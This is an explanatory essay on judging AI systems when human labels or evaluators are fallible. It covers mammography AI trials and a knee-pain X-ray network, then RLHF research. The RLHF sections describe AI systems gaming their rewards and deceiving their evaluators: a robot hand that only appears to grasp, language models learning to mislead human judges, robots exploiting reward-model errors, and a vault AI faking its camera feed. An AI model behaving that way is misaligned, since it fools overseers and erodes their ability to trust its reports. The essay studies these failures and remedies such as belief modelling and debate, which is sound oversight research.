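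The system's false-negative rate, the share of cancers it missed, was 9.4 percentage points lower than that of the original American readers, and its false-positive rate was 5.7 points lower. In Britain, where two people read each mammogram, its false-negative rate was 2.7 points lower than the first reader's, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and its false-positive rate was 1.2 points lower.

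The follow-up makes this test much more informative than a comparison with a panel would have been, because the system could get credit for flagging a tumour that the original readers missed but that was found later. The comparison probably still favoured the radiologists a little, which makes the system's lead more convincing. Their suspicions led to prompt biopsies, while a woman whom only the system flagged had to wait for symptoms or another screening. If both missed a tumour and it stayed undetected throughout the follow-up, both were counted as correct.

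A longer follow-up would catch more of these, but it would also count more tumours that only began to grow after the mammogram. Failing to see those isn't a mistake, yet each would lower the measured accuracy of the readers and the system. A longer follow-up also delays the results, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time they arrive.

### The Swedish trial

The MASAI trial in Sweden avoided some of these problems by using AI on new patients. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, a model scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the others. The model also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

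*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results. Sensitivity here is the share of known cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without a known cancer whom it correctly cleared.

| Result | With AI support | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
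| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), a position paper by an expert panel. AI support also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

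The random assignment is a big advantage because both groups should have started with about the same number of hidden tumours. The researchers could then compare interval cancers between them without knowing which mammograms anyone had misread. A suspicion first raised by the AI could also lead to a biopsy straight away.

Lund University headlined its announcement "Fewer missed cancer cases", which goes a little beyond the evidence. There were 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial met its main aim of showing that AI support was no more than 20% worse, which is valuable given that AI also reduced reading work by 44%.

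The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant. However, the published percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, which is 76 more, while there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. The difference of 65 could partly reflect chance, tumours that would have appeared after the two-year follow-up, and tumours that would never have caused trouble.

Finding cancers of this last kind is called *overdiagnosis*. A comment on the 2020 Google study, published by FE News, lists it among the harms of screening, because a woman may go through treatment she didn't need. A biopsy can correctly show that the tissue is cancerous, but not whether the cancer would ever have made the woman ill.

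Overdiagnosis can also make a screening method look more sensitive. Suppose that all 76 extra cancers in the AI group had been harmless and that the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93. Sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to

338 / (338 + 93) ≈ 78.4%.

More than two-thirds of the reported increase could therefore have occurred without preventing a single interval cancer.

That case is deliberately extreme, and there is evidence against it. The European panel sees a sign of real benefit in the fact that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Invasive cancers can spread, so many of them could plausibly have become dangerous. Gommers and colleagues also counted fewer large interval cancers with AI (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), although they present these figures as descriptive. A small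 invasive tumour might still grow too slowly to cause harm. The next screening rounds would give better evidence, because they should find fewer cancers in the AI group if AI had simply found dangerous cancers earlier.

### Training a model on pain

For some conditions, neither a biopsy nor a later diagnosis is the obvious reference standard. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale. *Artificial Intelligence Model Assists Knee Osteoarthritis Diagnosis via Determination of K-L Grade* (2025) explains that the grade reflects narrowing of the joint space, bony growths and hardening of the bone. A specialist may grade the same knee differently on another day. The grade is also a poor guide to pain, since some people with badly damaged joints feel little pain while others with a low grade have severe pain.

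In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. Stress or other conditions outside the knee might add to their pain, or the grade might leave out painful damage. The grade's designers developed it decades ago in white British populations, so it could miss problems that are more common in other groups.

Pierson and colleagues (2021) tested this with X-rays from 4,172 people in the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running American study. They trained a network to predict how much pain each patient reported in the knee, on a scale of 100 points. The network also learned to predict the radiologists' grade and 18 other features, which helped it to pick up medically relevant details, but pain was its main target. They then used 1,295 patients whom the network hadn't seen to fit the equation

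pain = a + b × group + c × severity,

where "group" is 1 for Black patients and 0 for everyone else. The value of b is the pain gap between patients with equally severe arthritis. If a better measure of severity makes b smaller, it accounts for more of the gap. They did the same for income and education.

| Pain gap, in points | No measure of severity | Radiologists' grade | Network's prediction |
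|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

The radiologists' grade accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain and the network's prediction for 43%. Since the network's only input was the X-ray, the image must contain information related to pain that the grade leaves out. The network's finer scale doesn't fully explain its advantage. When Pierson and colleagues reduced the predictions to five levels, the predictions still accounted for 4.5 times as much of the gap as the grade did, and they matched the grade for only 49% of knees.

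A model trained to copy the radiologists' grades would have repeated the omission, and a test against those grades would have counted the omission as correct. The omission could also affect treatment, because patients with higher grades are more likely to get surgery. In a simulation, using the network's score instead of the grade raised the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for a knee replacement from 11% to 22%. Pierson and colleagues call this analysis speculative because they didn't observe how surgeons decide.

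### Damage in the knee or a clue to something else?

An X-ray can contain information unrelated to the joint. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks on knee X-rays from the same collection to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The predictions were surprisingly accurate, even though knees don't show what people eat. The networks were using *shortcuts*, patterns that happen to go along with the answer. Healthcare in Europe quotes one of the researchers as saying that a network could even learn the year an X-ray was taken.

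The pain network might similarly have picked up signs of a patient's race, weight or clinic. If it had learned to recognise Black patients and predict more pain for them, adding its prediction to the equation would shrink the racial gap without revealing anything about their knees.

Pierson and colleagues anticipated this objection. The network's score still predicted pain after they allowed for race, income and education, and it did so better than the grade within each group. It also predicted pain after they allowed for body weight, age and clinic. When they tested the network on patients from a clinic left out of its training, it accounted for 31% of the racial gap on average, compared with 7% for the grade. These checks make it unlikely that the network relied only on shortcuts, but they don't show how much of the 43% came from shortcuts.

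In a more informative experiment, they trained a network on data with no Black patients, so it couldn't have learned a direct link between being Black and reporting more pain. It still reduced the racial gap 2.3 times as much as the grade did, which is good evidence that the grade misses something relevant. Networks trained on equally large but diverse datasets reduced the gap 4.9 times as much as the grade did, on average. This further improvement is harder to interpret, because diverse data could have taught the networks about kinds of damage that are more common in Black patients, or simply how to recognise those patients.

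Reported pain is not a direct measure of damage either. Patients know best how much their knees hurt, but they may not know why. People may use a pain scale differently, and UNC School of Medicine reports that stress caused by racism can add to Black patients' pain. *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain* (Hill, Byrum and colleagues, 2023), which predicted pain from more than 50,000 X-rays, also emphasizes that causes inside and outside the knee affect how patients perceive pain.

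These influences limit how well any X-ray can predict pain. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain between patients, though this was better than the grade's 10%. Patients' reports are still useful as a check on radiologists, because stress doesn't show on an X-ray and shouldn't cause patients to overlook the same damage that radiologists do. The influences are a more serious problem when they correlate with something visible, such as body weight, which a network could then learn to treat as a sign of damage.

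Pierson and colleagues couldn't identify what the network was responding to. If researchers could identify the feature, radiologists could look for it and surgeons could check whether it corresponds to damage in the joint. A trial could also offer treatment to people with a low grade but a high score from the network. If treating the knee relieved their pain more than it did for people with equally severe pain and a low score, that would be strong evidence that the network had detected a joint problem the grade doesn't measure.

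## The robot hand that only appeared to grasp

Unlike a tumour, which looks the same whatever a radiologist concludes about it, a robot in training changes its behaviour according to what its evaluators like. If they misread certain scenes, the robot can learn to produce those scenes.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the best-known case. People watched clips of a simulated robot that was meant to grasp objects, and training rewarded the behaviour they preferred. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

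As with the photograph of the giant beer can, the mistake was possible because a camera flattens depth. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge distance, and reports that this dealt with the problem. It published an animation and a brief description, but no figures on how often the hand only appeared to grasp before or after the change.

Similar stories are common. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 firsthand accounts of AI systems surprising their developers, including by getting around human oversight of physical manipulation tasks. The collection includes only cases selected for being surprising, so it doesn't show how often they occur.

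### From preferences to a reward

The robot's training was an early form of *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model to produce what human evaluators prefer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe the method:

1. The robot acts in a simulation, at first more or less at random.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
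3. A separate network, the *reward model*, learns to predict these choices.
4. Training adjusts the robot's *policy*, the rule that selects its movements, to get higher scores from the reward model.

These steps run at the same time, so people keep judging new behaviour as the robot improves. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. The robot went through about 70 hours of simulated experience, and the reward model scored nearly all of it without human input.

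The reward model gives each clip a score, and it predicts people's choices with the formula

P(first clip preferred) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. To allow for human error, the method assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time. It therefore expects them to pick even a far worse clip about 5% of the time.

This allowance works for careless clicks but not for a misperception that most evaluators share. If people consistently prefer a clip of the hand hovering in front of the object over one where it visibly misses, the reward model will fit their choices best by giving hovering a high score.

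The method also trains several reward models and asks people about the clips on which the models' predictions differ most, but these features have the same limitation. If people consistently approve of hovering, the models' predictions about it will tend to agree, and the method will be unlikely to show people similar clips again.

The method also collects new comparisons throughout training. Without them, a program learning the video game Pong sometimes avoided losing points but never tried to score. New comparisons can correct a reward model that predicts people's preferences incorrectly. The robot hand's reward model had apparently learned what people liked, but those people were wrong about what they were seeing.

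### Training as a search for mistakes

A benchmark's images are fixed before testing, so if 5% of them fool the annotators, that share stays at 5% no matter how many models are tested. But in RLHF, the policy produces the clips that people and the reward model judge, and whatever earns a high score becomes more common.

Many versions of RLHF include a penalty for moving too far from the policy's original behaviour. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, use a known formula for the policy that best balances this penalty against the reward:

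new share of a behaviour = old share × e^(r/β) / Z

Here r is the behaviour's reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z is the number that makes the new shares add up to 100%.

Suppose that a randomly moving hand happens to block the camera in just the right way in one clip out of 1,000. If those clips became a benchmark, at most one label in 1,000 would be wrong for this reason. Now suppose that each such clip earns a reward of 1, every other clip earns 0, and β is 0.1. The share of deceptive clips after training is

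0.001 × e¹⁰ / (0.001 × e¹⁰ + 0.999) ≈ 96%.

An error too rare to affect a benchmark score can therefore account for almost everything a trained policy does. The policy only has to make the movement occasionally and receive more reward for it. Nobody has to design the trick, and the policy needs no information about how human sight works.

The robot case also differs from a shared illusion because only the evaluators have to be mistaken. When a vision-language model and its annotators both misjudge an illusion, they give the same wrong answer. The robot's policy, however, could use accurate information about where the object is and still put the hand in front of it, because the evaluators reward that.

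### Rewarding what people believe happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a theory of RLHF for evaluators who see only part of what happens. An evaluator watches a clip, forms a belief about the events behind it, and prefers clips whose events seem more valuable on average. The theory uses four quantities:

- The *true return*, G, is the value of what actually happened.
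- The *observed return*, G_obs, is the value the evaluator expects, averaged over the events that could explain the clip and weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each one is.
- The *overestimation error* is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't.
- The *underestimation error* is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero if it doesn't.

Averaging over everything a policy does gives its true value, J, and its apparent value, J_obs. They are related by

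J_obs = J + average overestimation − average underestimation.

Ordinary RLHF treats people's choices as if those people had seen everything, so it maximises J_obs. Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error and apparent value are both higher than those of the truly best policy, and *overjustification* if its average underestimation error and true value are both lower than those of that policy.

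In their examples, an assistant installs software and the evaluator reads only a log. If evaluators are too quick to assume success when the log shows nothing about an installation, training favours hiding the error messages from failed installations, which is deceptive inflation. If they are too quick to assume failure, training favours filling the log with details they would rather not read, to prove that the installation worked. This is overjustification, because the assistant gives up some real value to make a better impression.

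The main theorem shows that a policy that maximises J_obs but not J must exhibit deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a policy that maximises J but not J_obs. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same view. Under that assumption, RLHF finds a policy that maximises J_obs if it has unlimited comparisons and people choose according to their beliefs, with a particular pattern of random error.

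The proof follows from the equation above. The policy that looks best has a higher J_obs but a lower J than the truly best policy, so its overestimation minus its underestimation must be larger. If its overestimation is higher, the policy shows deceptive inflation, since its J_obs is also higher. Otherwise its underestimation must be lower, and since its J is lower too, the policy shows overjustification.

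The theorem doesn't show that looking good and being good will conflict in any particular task. They wouldn't conflict if evaluators knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly, because someone who knew that the hand always hovers wouldn't be impressed by the view. But people judge clips because they don't know how the policy behaves.

### Hovering and a real attempt compared

Suppose the robot can either try to grasp a ball or hover in front of it. A real attempt succeeds 60% of the time. A success is worth 1, and anything else is worth 0. Hovering always looks like a grasp to the evaluators, and when they see what looks like a grasp, they think it is 80% likely to be real. They recognise a failed attempt as a failure.

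| | Real attempt | Hovering |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.60 | 0 |
| Apparent value | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Average overestimation | 0 | 0.80 |
| Average underestimation | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0 |

RLHF would choose hovering, even though it never achieves anything. This is deceptive inflation, because both the overestimation and the apparent value are higher than for a real attempt. It also technically meets the definition of overjustification, because the underestimation falls from 0.12 to 0 and the true value is lower. That label seems odd for a policy that reveals nothing. The underestimation disappears only because hovering never produces a real success to underrate.

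Making the evaluators more sceptical doesn't help. Real grasps and hovering look the same to them, so doubt reduces the reward for both in the same proportion. If they believe an apparent grasp with probability q, a real attempt earns 0.6q on average and hovering earns q, so hovering earns more whenever q is above zero. If they believed only one apparent grasp in ten, for example, hovering would still earn 0.10 and a real attempt 0.06.

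A second camera that removed the doubt would reverse the order, with real attempts earning 0.60 and hovering earning 0. Even a poor second camera might be enough. If it exposed hovering in a fraction c of cases, depending on where the ball lay, and changed nothing else, hovering would earn 0.8 × (1 − c). That is less than the 0.48 earned by real attempts if c is above 40%.

That calculation includes only the two behaviours in the table. With further training, the robot might find a position that looks like a grasp from both cameras, which would earn 0.80 again. OpenAI's white lines could have the same weakness. They made one false grasp visible, but any other movement that fooled people despite the lines would still have earned a reward.

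### Modelling the evaluators' beliefs

Developers could try to infer what evaluators believed when they gave their feedback, instead of improving what evaluators see. If an evaluator approves of hovering because they think the robot has grasped the ball, the training system could credit the approval to grasping.

Applied to the example, the method would work as follows. Let g be the value of a real grasp and h the value of hovering, with a visible failure worth 0. The feedback shows that people value an apparent grasp at 0.8, and the model of their beliefs shows that they thought it 80% likely to be real. Therefore

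0.8g + 0.2h = 0.8.

The intended solution is g = 1 and h = 0, but g = 0.75 and h = 1 fit equally well. With the second pair, hovering is worth 1 and a real attempt is worth 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, so training would still produce hovering even though the model of people's beliefs was exactly right.

Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the *ambiguity*. It consists of all the changes to the values that would leave every human judgement the same. Here, raising h by 1 and lowering g by 0.25 cancel out in people's expectations, so the feedback doesn't change, and more feedback on the same view cannot resolve the ambiguity.

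Feedback on a different view can determine g and h. Suppose that from another angle people think a grasp is only 30% likely, and they value what they see at 0.3. This gives a second equation, 0.3g + 0.7h = 0.3, and only g = 1 and h = 0 satisfy both equations. This works even if people are unsure in both views, as long as the system has the probability they gave to a grasp in each view and those probabilities differ enough.

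Lang and colleagues tested the approach on four versions of their software examples, using simulated evaluators with known beliefs. Ordinary RLHF learned the wrong behaviour in all four. The version that modelled the evaluators' beliefs learned the right behaviour in three and failed in the fourth because of the ambiguity. They attribute one of the successes to luck, since their theory predicted ambiguity there as well. They also prove that, without ambiguity, a small error in the belief model causes only a small error in the inferred values.

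Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an evaluator's beliefs in terms of *features*, such as whether the ball is in the robot's grip, because people don't assign probabilities to every sequence of events that could have produced a video. Each feature has a value, and the evaluator's judgement is the sum of these values, each weighted by how strongly the evaluator believes the feature is present.

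The choice of features affects how much ambiguity remains. If the grip is the only feature that matters, evaluators' approval of an apparent grasp shows that a grip is valuable, and hovering gets no credit because it involves no grip. If "hand in front of the ball" is a second feature, and evaluators never believe they are seeing it, their feedback contains no information about its value.

Developers would rarely know every feature that people use. Lang and Forré show that a broader model can replace the true one if it can represent everything the true one can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, which may already contain many human concepts, but they haven't tested this.

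A developer who knew that people mistake hovering for grasping could add another camera instead of modeling their beliefs. Belief models would therefore be most useful for mistakes that nobody has noticed, but it is hard to check a model's prediction that people are wrong without finding out what really happened.

### Convincing answers in text and code

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for the same effect in language models. The models answered questions about long passages and argued for their answers in one task, and wrote short programs in the other. The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers, with up to three minutes for each answer, and 10 students to judge the programs, with up to ten minutes for each program. The students could run the code and write their own tests.

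The table shows how often people accepted a wrong answer, measured on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

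People also approved more answers overall, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The students spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't trying less hard. But those programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the students wrote. On the reading task, the model became better at inventing supporting evidence and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer.

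Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later raised serious doubts about the training in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never saw the passages. The language model saw only the beginning of each passage, which in roughly 87% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

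When a newer model and its reward model both had the full passages, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original setup, it had stayed at about 50%. The newer model could also reason before answering. When the passages were removed again, its accuracy fell to near chance, but it no longer got worse as its reward rose. The missing passages therefore explain much, but not all, of the result.

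Another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes Wen and colleagues' reply. They argue that shortened inputs are common in practice, and say they deliberately withheld the passages from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the study with human judges and reran only one of the three setups, so the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from those models still stands. But the reading experiment is poor evidence about RLHF in general, because neither the model nor its reward model had much chance of finding the right answer. It resembles the robot hand case, where the camera view didn't show whether the hand was holding the ball. Providing the full passage had much the same effect as a second camera, because answering correctly then became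 a good way to earn a reward.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025), a separate study, reports that after RLHF more than 80% of a model's responses got the highest rating from evaluators, well above the share before training. When the model was tested as a shopping assistant, empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and misleading uses of true statements all became more common. This shows that ratings and misleading language can rise together, but not that the evaluators gave higher ratings *because* the language misled them.

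### When another model judges the robot

Robot developers increasingly use vision-language models as judges in place of people, but these models also make perceptual errors. *RoboReward* (2026) describes tests of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robotics. The model gave full marks to a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel, and two points out of five to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer. People can easily spot these mistakes, so they aren't shared errors, but a robot trained on the model's scores can still learn to exploit them.

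To measure how this happens, Luo and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. A reward model called Robometer estimated the probability of success from eight frames of each attempt. For comparison, they trained other copies of the same policy on the simulator's record of whether the right drawer had opened.

| | Opened the right drawer | Failed and opened the wrong drawer further |
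|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% |
| After training on Robometer's scores | 27% | 25% |
| After training on the simulator's record | 31% | 16% |

Robometer looked good on the success rate and on the usual test of a reward model, which measures how often the model scores a random success above a random failure. Robometer did so 85% of the time, but most of the failures were attempts that achieved very little. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, it scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

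The formula for the new shares explains why both outcomes became more common. Before training, successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer failures 0.61, and all attempts together 0.32, which implies an average of about 0.18 for the other failures. Suppose every attempt earned its group's average. With 1/β = 1.5, which roughly matches the rise in successes, successes would go from 17% to 26% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 21%, while the share of low-scoring failures would shrink. Hovering scored higher than the right behaviour in the worked example, but a wrong behaviour can become more common without doing so if it scores higher than most of what the policy was doing before.

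The effect also appeared on a real robot arm. In 120 trials for each kind of training, the policies trained on Robometer's scores failed by opening the wrong drawer 24% of the time, compared with 8% before training and 10% for those trained on the simulator's record. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two kinds of training is about 4 to 25 percentage points.

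Luo and colleagues propose a check that needs only one round of attempts by the untrained policy. Developers label each outcome, score every attempt with the reward model, and see whether wrong-object failures score above the average of the behaviours they could replace. In all nine experiments, the check correctly predicted whether these failures would become more common. The researchers made seven of the predictions before training. In one task, the robot had to stack a particular block, and they predicted which of three arrangements would lead to more wrong stacks. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two.

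This strongly supports the theory, but the check depends on correct labels. The researchers suggest that a person could label the videos by watching them when no simulator is available. That works for drawers, because a person can see which one opened, but it would have failed for the 2017 hand, because people watching from the same camera would have labelled hovering as a success. The simulator could have supplied the right labels, because it has to track which objects are touching.

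Luo and colleagues also found a fix. After each attempt, they put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its original position in the simulator, rendered the frames again and had Robometer score the new frames. An attempt that opened only the wrong drawer now looked as if the robot had done nothing. In simulation, wrong-drawer failures rose by only about 2 points, and successes rose by 14. The fix wouldn't have helped with hovering either, because the hovering robot didn't move any unnamed objects.

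### The diamond and the camera

The white lines worked because the researchers knew what was wrong with the picture. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) addresses the case where people can't tell what is wrong. In its thought experiment, an AI system controls a vault that protects a diamond. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan and carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people.

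Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. One such plan might let a thief take the diamond and might also alter the camera so that it still shows a diamond. More cameras would help, and the report recommends several independent sensors. But a sophisticated enough plan might fool them all, and people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system meant to guard it.

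The system's prediction could still contain the missing information. To predict that somebody's alteration of the camera will make it show a diamond, the network must represent that alteration in some form. The researchers therefore consider training an additional part, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the network's internal state. It would be trained on simple cases where people are sure of the answer.

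Two different reporters could pass this training. A *direct translator* converts the information in the network into an answer, while a *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the video. They give the same answer whenever people are right, which includes all the simple cases. When the camera shows a false picture, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

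Wrong labels would favour the human simulator, which predicts people's answers, just as they favoured the model that shared the annotators' illusions in the earlier example of 1,000 images. If someone removed the 50 wrong labels, the simulator and a model that reports the truth would both match the remaining 950 perfectly. The labels would then favour neither model, though the two would still disagree about the next illusion.

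*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves general versions of both results. It considers systems that do as well as possible on their goal under any change in conditions. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the system can learn their pattern, every such system that keeps pursuing the training reward will give the answers the evaluator would believe. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a system that gives the answers the evaluator would believe, provided that training does not favor some systems over others that do equally well in it.

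The second result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't show that honest systems are unlikely. Real training favors some of the systems that fit the data over others, and translating what is already in the network might be simpler than imitating a person. The result also doesn't rule out methods that examine a network's internal workings instead of only rewarding its answers. Debate is another approach, meant to give the judge more help.

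Researchers could look for the difference in a simulation like the one with the robot hand. They could train a model on clips in which people can see clearly whether the hand is holding the ball, then ask it about clips in which the hand is only hovering. If the model answered that the hand was holding the ball, it might be predicting what people would conclude, or it might have misread the clip. To tell which, the researchers would need to check whether the model's internal state contained the hand's true position, as Watanabe and colleagues did for the correct dot in their little-known illusion.

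## Debate and other help for a judge who cannot see well enough

In a debate, two AI systems defend different answers to a question, and a weaker judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training systems this way on tasks that people can't judge unaided. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so that both systems would do best by telling the truth. Their main experiment used images.

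### A debate in a few pixels

The images were handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. The judge was a network that never saw a whole digit. Irving and colleagues trained it to name the digit from four or six pixels, picked at random from the pen strokes. The debate went as follows:

1. Two players see the whole digit. The honest one names the correct digit and the liar names another.
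2. They take turns revealing one pixel from the strokes, until the judge has four or six in all.
3. The judge scores the two named digits on how well they fit the pixels, and the player whose digit scores higher wins.

The players can only choose which real pixels to show the judge. Each player tested thousands of continuations on the judge before every move, so the results approximate optimal play by both.

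In a second version, the liar doesn't commit to a digit. The judge chooses among all ten, and the liar wins if the judge picks any wrong one.

| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar not committed | Debate, liar committed to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The fairest comparison is between the first two columns, because the judge chooses among ten digits in both. Debate raises accuracy by 15 points with six pixels and by 11.5 with four, even though a player trying to fool the judge picks half of the pixels. In the last column the judge only compares two digits, which is easier. But Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies, and counted the honest player as the winner only if it won all nine.

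The honest player has an advantage because every pixel comes from the true digit. If the digit is a 7 and the liar claims it is a 1, the liar needs pixels that a 1 would also have, while the honest player needs only one or two that a 1 would lack, such as the far end of the top bar. Commitment adds to this advantage because it lets the honest player choose pixels that count against one particular lie.

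The lies that worked were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, such as calling a 5 an 8. An 8 has strokes almost everywhere a 5 does, so the 5's pixels are little evidence against the lie. The honest player would need to show a gap where an 8 would have ink, but the rules allowed only pixels from the strokes. Irving and colleagues think this restriction explains why these lies worked most often.

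This judge was wrong because it had seen too little, and each well-chosen pixel gave it some of the missing information. A person looking at the checker shadow already has every pixel and still gets the answer wrong.

### Reducing a dispute to one small check

Suppose two players disagree about the number of birds in a huge photograph, and the judge has no time to count them. The first player gives a total and a count for each half. If the total is wrong, at least one of the half counts must be wrong too, and the second player says which. They then divide that half in the same way, and so on. After ten rounds they are disputing roughly a thousandth of the photograph, which is small enough for the judge to count the birds. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting prime numbers.

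In theory, debate lets a judge who can carry out only quick checks settle any question in the complexity class PSPACE, provided both players play perfectly. This class covers everything a computer can work out with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the work would take an astronomical amount of time. But the proof replaces the human judge with an algorithm that always carries out the final check correctly.

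Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could debate whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog. The judge couldn't see the photograph, and each player could reveal just one pixel. If the honest player said a spot was the cat's green eye, the liar could call it a blade of grass, but then had to explain why there was no green above or below it. In informal games, the players found lying extremely difficult. The researchers left formal experiments for later.

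### A judge who sees everything and is still wrong

Nobody seems to have tested debate on a visual illusion, so what follows is an argument, not a finding.

Suppose one player says that squares A and B in the checker-shadow illusion are the same shade, and the other says that A is darker. Explaining the illusion doesn't change how the squares look. People accept such explanations from a textbook because they trust it. But in a debate, an equally confident player says the opposite, and the false claim matches what the judge sees.

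The honest player can do better by asking the judge to cover everything except the two squares. Once the shadow and the neighbouring squares are hidden, A and B look the same. The judge doesn't have to understand the illusion or trust anyone. For the Müller-Lyer lines, the judge could mark the length of one line on a strip of paper and compare it with the other. A ruler laid along the sloping line would settle the figure with eleven dots.

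Help should therefore work when a player can reduce the claim to a check whose result the judge perceives correctly. The judge also has to accept that the check answers the question, so the liar could respond with a different cover, dark around one square and light around the other, which would create a new illusion. The honest player might then copy a piece of one square and move it until it touches the other. Any difference in shade would show up as an edge.

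Irving and colleagues worried that judges might reject a correct argument against something they already believed. One remedy they suggested is a majority vote of several judges, but that wouldn't help with an illusion that fools most people. They also suggested finding out which kinds of question people judge badly, which seems more useful here because vision scientists already know a good deal about when people misjudge lengths and shades.

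For some errors, the honest player has no check to propose. If a robot hand blocks the camera's view of a ball, covering or enlarging parts of the frame won't show whether the hand is holding it. Irving and colleagues similarly say that debating a coin flip is useless if the judge never sees the coin. A second camera would help, but its view would settle the question, and the debate's only role would be to direct the judge to it.

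Debate may help judges with some medical scans but not others. All 24 radiologists saw the gorilla in the lung scan once somebody showed it to them, so an honest player would only have had to point to it. But suppose a model detects a tumour from a texture that radiologists can't see even when they know where to look. The other player says the tissue is normal, and it looks normal to the judge. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes the general problem. A system may recognise a pattern that it can't put into words, and debate training might then reward it for choosing an answer that is easier to defend over a more accurate one. The network that predicted knee pain from X-rays would be in this position, because nobody knows what it was responding to. For the tumour, it might be more productive to debate whether the patient should have a biopsy.

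Sometimes a picture doesn't settle the question, as may be true of the color of a dress in unclear lighting. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a player who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. But a judge to whom the fabric looks plainly white may be hard to convince.

An experiment to test this would be cheap. The figure with eleven dots would suit it because almost everyone gets it wrong and the correct answer is known. One group of judges could see only the figure, a second could also read a debate about it, and a third could read the debate and use any ruler or cover the players proposed. If the argument above is right, the third group should do much better than the second.

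### Debates about stories and pictures

Research on scalable oversight has mostly used judges who lack information or expertise, as in the pixel experiment. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people judged debates about a text that the debaters could quote. A quotation works much like a revealed pixel because the debater selects it but doesn't write it.

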